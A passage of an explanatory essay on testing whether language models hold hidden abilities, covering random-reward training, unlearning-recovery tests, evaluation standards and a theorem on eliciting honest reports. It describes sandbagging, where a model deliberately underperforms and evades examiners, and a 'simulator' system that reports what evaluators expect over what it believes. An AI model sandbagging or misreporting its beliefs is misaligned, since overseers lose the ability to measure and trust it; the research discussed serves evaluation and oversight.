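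*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. But it reports agreement that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

Whether a gain shows that a model is smarter than its score depends as much on the cause of the gain as on its size. The gains from random rewards showed that the Qwen model contained something its first score had missed, and the shortened questions showed that much of this could be memory. A model can contain an answer without being able to work it out, just as Kevin recognised the Ming vases but couldn't detect forgeries. Shao and colleagues changed their account in 2026, revising their paper's summary to warn that random rewards can give Qwen models large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

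### Random rewards as a measuring tool

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, propose using random rewards to measure what a model could do after further training. Unlike a probe's labels, coin flips carry no information about which answers are right. The researchers call what a model can attain under stated limits on its training its reachability. (Li and colleagues used "reachable" differently, for answers that a search can find without any training.)

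Mao and colleagues tested OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights whose developers released copies saved throughout its training. Its initial training, on mostly web text, covered 3,896 billion tokens. Mid-training then used a smaller selection of better and more specialised material. Mao and colleagues took 25 copies from initial training and 12 from mid-training, and trained each for 500 steps, four times with correct rewards and eight times with random ones. They found three stages.

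Early copies were "dormant". After 34 billion tokens, correct rewards raised the score on arithmetic word problems by an average of 0.4 points and random rewards by 0.5. Later copies were "receptive", meaning they improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. At the end of the first stage, the score started at 2.5%, and correct rewards raised it by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added only 4.3. The first copy from mid-training was "autodidactic", or self-taught. Its score started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

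Some of these differences did not show up in the benchmark score. Two copies both scored 3.5% before the extra training, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%. Correct rewards provide only a little information, at most 2,000 bits for four answers at each of 500 steps. It's therefore reasonable to think the second copy had already learned more of what it needed.

Another experiment tested whether the later copies improved only because they wrote better answers to begin with. Mao and colleagues saved answers written by one copy, assigned them random rewards, and trained two copies on them, then repeated this with answers written by the other copy. When the answers came from the copy at the end of the first stage, that copy gained an average of 0.6 points and the copy from early mid-training gained 4.5. When the answers came from the mid-training copy, the first-stage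 copy gained 2.9 points and the mid-training copy gained 13.7. Since both copies trained on the same answers and rewards each time, the difference in their gains must come from the copies themselves.

When the researchers replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one copy's score on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the score never went above 23%. Random tokens have no solution to learn, so the first result is good evidence that the training strengthened a way of answering that the copy already had.

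To guard against memorised questions, the researchers used a program to generate the word problems from templates and kept 200 of them for testing. The model is unlikely to have memorised the answers to those 200, but it could have seen many similar problems, because mid-training included problems in the same style and the training questions of GSM8K. This may be why random rewards began to work at that point. Mao and colleagues accept this, and say that earlier practice at the skill is part of what they want to measure. Testing a copy of the model mid-trained without the mathematical material would show how much that practice contributed.

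Training with random rewards is not yet a reliable tool. Across the 12 mid-training copies, its average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three gained more than 10 points. Mao and colleagues had also chosen their training settings after 1,224 exploratory runs.

Reporting the best run makes the results look even better, and it lets some information about the answers back in. Choosing the best of eight runs requires grading them, and that choice can supply up to 3 bits. Mao and colleagues point out that even one bit is enough to pick a perfect model over a poor one. The average over all runs is therefore better evidence than the highest score.

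A failure with random rewards is also hard to interpret. The copy from the end of the first stage barely responded to random rewards, yet it averaged 82% with correct ones. A success doesn't show that a model learned to reason, either. Mao and colleagues allow that a copy might only have found a more reliable way to produce correct answers. They suggest comparing pass@k before and after training, which would help show whether the copy could already find those answers occasionally.

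### Retraining on unrelated facts

Random rewards can't distinguish memory from reasoning, but researchers sometimes want to detect memory itself. For example, developers may want a model to lose dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. Unlearning methods change the model until it stops giving those facts, but it may still contain them.

Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. They retrained the model on some of the unlearned facts and tested it on others that nobody could infer from them. The two sets had to differ because retraining supplies the answers, so a model that had never known the retrained facts could still pass a test on them. Most of the lost accuracy on the other facts returned.

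In a hypothetical example, a model chooses among four possible birth years for each of 200 people. It gets 80% right before unlearning and 30% afterwards, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A researcher retrains it on the birth years of 100 of these people and tests it on the other 100. If it gets 70% of those right, it has recovered 40 of the 50 points it lost. One person's birth year doesn't reveal an unrelated person's, so the retraining can't have supplied the missing years and must have undone whatever was stopping the model from giving them.

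The evidence for hidden knowledge is still an output, but the split avoids circular reasoning because the method that produced this output, unlike the hint about light bulbs, didn't supply the answer.

The argument holds only if the two sets of facts are independent. If some of the people in the test were twins of people in the training set, the model could work out their birth years. It could also learn a pattern in the test, for example that the right answer is usually one of the middle two years. A researcher can check for both problems by retraining a model in the same way when it has never seen any of the facts. If that model scores 25% on the test, the retraining supplied nothing useful. If it scores 40%, only the 30 points above that in the example's 70% are evidence of hidden knowledge.

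Facts may remain in a model even if retraining fails to bring them back, but researchers can still use retraining to compare unlearning methods. A method is better if less of the lost accuracy returns after the same retraining. Ideally, the model would recover no more accuracy than one that never learned the facts.

Hong and colleagues also found, in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), that unlearning methods can stop a model from showing knowledge of a concept while leaving recoverable traces of it in the weights, according to Mao and colleagues' summary. Such a trace is weaker evidence than a correct answer, because the model may be unable to use it. But it can reveal knowledge that a particular retraining run fails to bring back.

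The same split could test a claim that a model knows more facts than its benchmark score shows. The researcher would train the model on unrelated questions in the same format and see whether its score on the original questions rises. Learning one person's birth year doesn't teach the model another's. The test is much harder to do for skills, because addition problems share a method and practice on one helps with the next. If a model gets better at adding after practising on other sums, it may have had the skill all along, or it may have just learned it.

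## What the cases require of evidence

Retraining a model on unrelated facts is a good test of hidden knowledge because it can't supply the missing answers. The methods in the other cases could supply more of what they tested for, and not every researcher checked for this.

| Case | Said to be hidden | Brought out by | What the method could supply | Control | How the claim fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
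| Rats in a maze | The route | Food at the end | A motive, but no directions | Rats that had food from the start | Upheld |
| Clever Hans | Arithmetic and reading | A questioner who knew the answer | A sign to stop tapping | Questioners who didn't know the answer | Refuted |
| Facilitated communication | Literacy | A helper's hand | The whole message | Different pictures for typist and helper | Refuted in nearly every test |
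| Unresponsive patients | Following commands | Brain recordings | Automatic reactions to speech | Rest periods that also began with speech | Upheld for many patients |
| Faulty answer keys and tests | Right answers that lost marks | Corrected marking | Marks for wrong answers, if the marker is lenient | Independent reviewers | Settled question by question |
| Tower of Hanoi | The solution method | A request for a program | A computer to make the moves | None for a memorised program | Upheld for stating the method, not for following it |
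| ARC-AGI-3 | Skill at unfamiliar games | Software that keeps earlier reasoning | Memory | A weaker model with the same features | Upheld if memory counts as a test condition |
| Grammar | Knowledge of grammar | Probabilities of paired sentences | A contrast between two sentences | Pairs that mislead a simple word counter | Upheld for the features tested |
| Unspoken facts | Facts the model never states | A trained probe | A preference for one style of name | None with false names in that style | Open |
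| Base models | Skills credited to later training | Hundreds of tries | Lucky guesses | A check of the written reasoning | Mostly upheld, to varying degrees |
| Thirteen trained numbers | School mathematics | A tiny update | At most 208 bits | A random network, in a related study | Upheld for the ingredients of the skill |
| Random rewards | Mathematical reasoning | Coin flips | A push towards habits and memories | Newly written problems | Doubtful, since memory explains much of the gain |
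| Unlearned facts | Facts the model stopped giving | Retraining on other facts | Familiarity with the test format | Facts that give no clue to each other | Upheld |

The method may give the subject something it lacked, as food gave the rats a reason to hurry, as long as it doesn't supply the ability being tested. Both claims that failed outright depended on a person who knew the answer and was in contact with the subject.

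### Standards for a test

Researchers should choose the method and set a limit on its tries or training before they see any results. Otherwise they can keep searching until something works. Choosing routes through a network at random worked as well as the designed searches for better routes when both had the same number of tries, though the designed searches had looked impressive before that comparison.

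*Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) shows how easily researchers can add a check after the main study. The main study consisted of 300 trials on three models. The researchers then ran 90 more trials, explicitly asking for a kind of solution that doesn't rely on cause and effect, to confirm that the models could produce it. Each model did so in 80% to 87% of its trials. The paper acknowledges that these trials were exploratory and had no registered plan, and it recommends setting the sample size and success criterion in advance. Because an explicit request also tells the model what kind of answer to give, the trials show what the models can produce on request but are weaker evidence of what they would come up with on their own.

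Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose in *PREP-Eval* that evaluators register their goals, design and plan before they run a test, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. Evaluators may change the plan later, but they must record and justify the change. Readers can then tell whether a success came from the planned test or was the best of several. Carro and colleagues worry mainly about companies that report only flattering benchmarks, but anyone who believes a model has a hidden ability is also tempted to report only the results that support that belief.

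The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for the institute's researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, and report failures as well as successes. It counts internet access as an elicitation technique. That makes sense for the institute's purpose of finding out what a malicious user could do with a model, since such a user would also have internet access. But if a model finds an answer online, its success is not evidence that it could have produced the answer without searching.

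The researcher also has to apply the method to a subject that lacks the ability but is otherwise similar, and such a subject is hard to find. Short programs brought out school mathematics in a real model but almost none in a random network. The random network lacked English as well as arithmetic, so the comparison can't rule out that a short program taught some arithmetic to a model that could already read. A model trained on ordinary text without the mathematics would be a better control. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind for unlearning. Training an unlearned model on harmless text tends to bring back the forgotten content, and ideally the same training would not produce that content in a model trained without it.

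The strongest tests use questions whose answers the elicitation method could not have taught the model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) split the facts that a model had unlearned into five groups of 157, retrained the model on four, and tested it on the fifth. For facts from the model's original training, such as the years of twentieth-century events, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning for every unlearning method they tried.

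The 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80% on questions with four options, a model that had lost every fact would still score 25% by guessing, which would count as recovering 31%. Recovering 88% means scoring about 70%, so the model has regained about 45 of the 55 points above chance, or 83%.

Deeb and Roger also used invented birthdays, where they could be most confident that one fact can't be inferred from another. They had to teach the model these facts first, and unlearning looked more robust on them than on real facts. They attribute this to the way the model learned the invented facts. Another possibility is that the real facts are not quite independent, though it's hard to see how a model could infer the dates of many events from the date of one.

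Chance and memory need separate checks. Researchers can usually calculate the probability of success by chance easily, provided they account for the number of tries. To rule out memory, they need new questions of the same kind as the old ones.

Anyone who claims that a model has a hidden ability should also say which result would refute the claim. When the evidence is that only a probe ranks the correct answer first, the claim should fail if the probe ranks false names from the same database first just as often. "The model may still know it, but the test was unfair" is a reasonable reply only if it leads to another test that the model could fail.

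### How much a pass should change our minds

Bayes' rule shows why controls matter so much. If $A$ means that the model has the ability, then after a pass

$$P(A \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(\text{pass} \mid A)\,P(A) + P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)}$$

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability. With her method, 90% of models that have the ability pass, and so do 60% of models that lack it. If the model passes, she should be 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%, confident that it has the ability, which is only slightly more than the 50% she started with.

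Excluding false passes would help her far more than a more powerful elicitation method. If every model with the ability passed, a pass would raise her confidence only to 62.5%. If 90% of them passed, as now, but the pass rate among models without the ability fell from 60% to 5%, a pass would make her 95% confident.

Searching for a method that works undoes most of this gain. If she tries ten independent methods, each with a false-pass rate of 5%, a model without the ability will pass at least one 40% of the time. A model with the ability will almost certainly pass at least one. If she reports only that the model passed, her readers should be about 71% confident that it has the ability, rather than 95%.

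The evidence needed also depends on how likely the ability seemed before the test. If she had thought it only 5% likely, a pass on one test that rarely gives false passes would raise her confidence to 49%. A claim that a horse can read needs better evidence than a claim that a rat has learned a maze, because it is less likely to begin with.

Repeating a test doesn't help if the same shortcut causes every pass. Clever Hans could have answered another thousand questions from people who knew the answers without strengthening the evidence that he could do arithmetic.

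### Errors that can be settled and skills that come in degrees

Anyone can settle a suspected marking error by rechecking the stored answers. Blocked answers are nearly as easy to confirm, since a researcher can remove the obstacle and rerun the same questions.

Facts are harder, but they are separate from one another, so researchers can retrain a model on some and test it on others. Skills are not as easy to separate. Deeb and Roger had to filter a benchmark of hazardous knowledge before using it, partly because some of its questions tested skills.

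Experiments also can't show how often a base model has to solve a problem before it counts as having a reasoning skill. A useful claim therefore includes how often the model succeeds, how much help it gets, and who picks out the right answer. People who agree on those details may still disagree about what the word "ability" means, and more testing won't settle that.

Freiesleben and Zezulka take a similar view of benchmarks in general. They treat the validity of a conclusion as a matter of degree, and recommend narrowing the conclusion until the evidence supports it. Their example is ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in pictures. When researchers rebuilt it with new pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The old scores were therefore reliable for ranking models but less so for estimating their exact accuracy.

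### Showing that an ability is absent

The opposite claim, that a model can't do something, has its own difficulties. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each try, it fails $n$ independent tries in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the failures at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from the research arm of the company APIsec, applies this rule to tests for harmful outputs. If a model produces no harmful output in 520 trials, the true rate could still be 0.57%, or about one in 174. The clean result is strong evidence against a rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 520 trials only 0.5% of the time. But it is almost no evidence against a rate of one in 10,000, at which a model would pass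 95% of the time.

The rule also applies to controls. If 20 models known to lack an ability all fail the test, the false-pass rate could still be about 14%. To support a claim that the rate is below 5%, a study needs 59 such failures and no false passes. Few of the studies in the table had close to that many independent controls.

The trials have to be independent. Benchmark questions often come in families with similar wording, and a model that fails one may fail the rest for the same reason. In one of Kaur's examples, each family contains 25 questions and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, so 520 questions provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 2%. If an expert tries a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts that as one trial, because the expert would have to start from scratch to get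 a second.

Even a correct calculation applies only to the conditions tested. If the model limited to eight-token answers had failed all 1,319 school mathematics problems, the rule would have put its success rate below about 0.2%. That limit would have been correct for eight-token answers but far too low for longer ones.

A failure is informative only if the method usually finds the ability where it exists. Checking this requires a positive control, which is a subject known to have the ability. For the brain recordings, the positive controls were patients who followed commands at the bedside, and the recordings detected a response in only 38% of them. Suppose that 5% of patients who can't follow commands pass by mistake. A doctor who starts from even odds should then give a patient who fails the recording a 39% chance of being able to follow commands. If the recordings had detected 90% of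 the capable patients, that chance would be about 10%.

The model may also be sandbagging, that is, deliberately scoring below its ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute exercise in which examiners who weren't told which models were sandbagging could not reliably identify them.

Repeated failure by many different models is better evidence of a limit, but it can still have other explanations. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a 2017 contest in which researchers submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, using surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, the best score for any of the six outcomes was 0.23. To conclude that such outcomes are unpredictable, researchers would have to show that the models were varied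 enough, the data set was large enough and the surveys had measured what matters. Similarly, someone who claims that a language model lacks an ability has to show that the testers tried different methods, gave each a fair budget and included everything the task requires.

### Training a model to report what it knows

Developers could skip much of this work if they could train a model to report its beliefs honestly and then ask it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) gives a proof that feedback on a model's behaviour can't guarantee honest reporting, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

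The main example is a weather reporter, an AI system that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Developers can check its answers about the measurements. They may also want to know whether the sun was shining, which the measurements don't show. The system might be able to infer this better than they can. But because the developers don't know the answer, they can only reward the system for agreeing with their best guess, rather than for being right.

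Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it gives the value the system considers most probable. If the system is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are also true. It therefore seems sensible to reward true answers on questions developers can check, and to hope that the system also answers the rest honestly.

In a variation on the example, suppose developers ask whether it was windy and mark the answers using the report. The wind gauge works throughout training, so their marks are always correct. One system learns to say what it believes about the wind, and another learns to say what someone reading the report would believe. Both give the same answers and earn the same rewards.

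Then the gauge jams and shows "no wind" every day. Both systems learn about the fault and can tell from the other measurements that it's probably windy. The first system outputs that answer, but the second outputs "no wind" because that's what a reader of the report would think. The second system knows as much about the weather as the first, so its wrong answer isn't evidence of ignorance.

In symbols, let $D$ be the system's answer, $y^*$ the value that is most probable given what the system observes, and $E$ the evaluator's judgment. The two systems pursue different goals:

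$$U_{\text{honest}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D = y^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad U_{\text{simulator}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D = E\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If $E = y^*$ in every training situation, the two goals reward the same behaviour in training. They reward different behaviour when the evaluator makes a mistake. According to the theorem, training may produce the simulator if the evaluator never errs in training but would err somewhere else, and the training method does not favour any one system over others that perform equally well in training.

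Marking mistakes during training can favor the simulator over the honest system. If the gauge had been jammed for part of the training and the developers had kept marking "no wind" as correct, the simulator would have earned more reward. A second theorem shows that when a system can learn to predict such mistakes, every system that performs optimally is a simulator. Random marking errors need not have this effect, because the system can't predict them.

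Clever Hans posed the same problem. Pfungst could tell whether the horse was doing the sum or watching the questioner because he could arrange questions that the questioner couldn't answer and still find out the right answer later. Developers can run similar tests on questions they can eventually check, but the theorem still applies if there are other situations in which the evaluator would be wrong.

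The proof assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, so "sunshine" means the same to both. It also assumes that the system is never mistaken about what it directly observes, and that every question asks for the value of one variable. The theorem about predictable mistakes also requires that the system's answer affect nothing except its reward.

Indifference is the most important assumption. Friedl and colleagues define it to mean that, for all the developers know, training may produce either the honest system or the simulator. It follows almost immediately that developers can't be certain of getting the honest one. The more substantial part of the proof shows that correct feedback gives them no way to rule out the simulator.

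The theorem doesn't establish how likely a simulator is. Training might favour honest reporting, for example if it's simpler to learn than a model of the evaluator's beliefs, but someone would have to show that it does. The theorem also doesn't cover systems whose concepts differ from ours, where it may be unclear what would count as an honest answer.

The impossibility result applies only to training that depends on behaviour alone, so developers might do better by looking inside the system. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which study a network's internal workings, to provide feedback. The developers would need a method that detects what the system believes rather than what an evaluator would believe. In the weather example, they could test a probe on days when the gauge is jammed and someone outside has recorded the wind.
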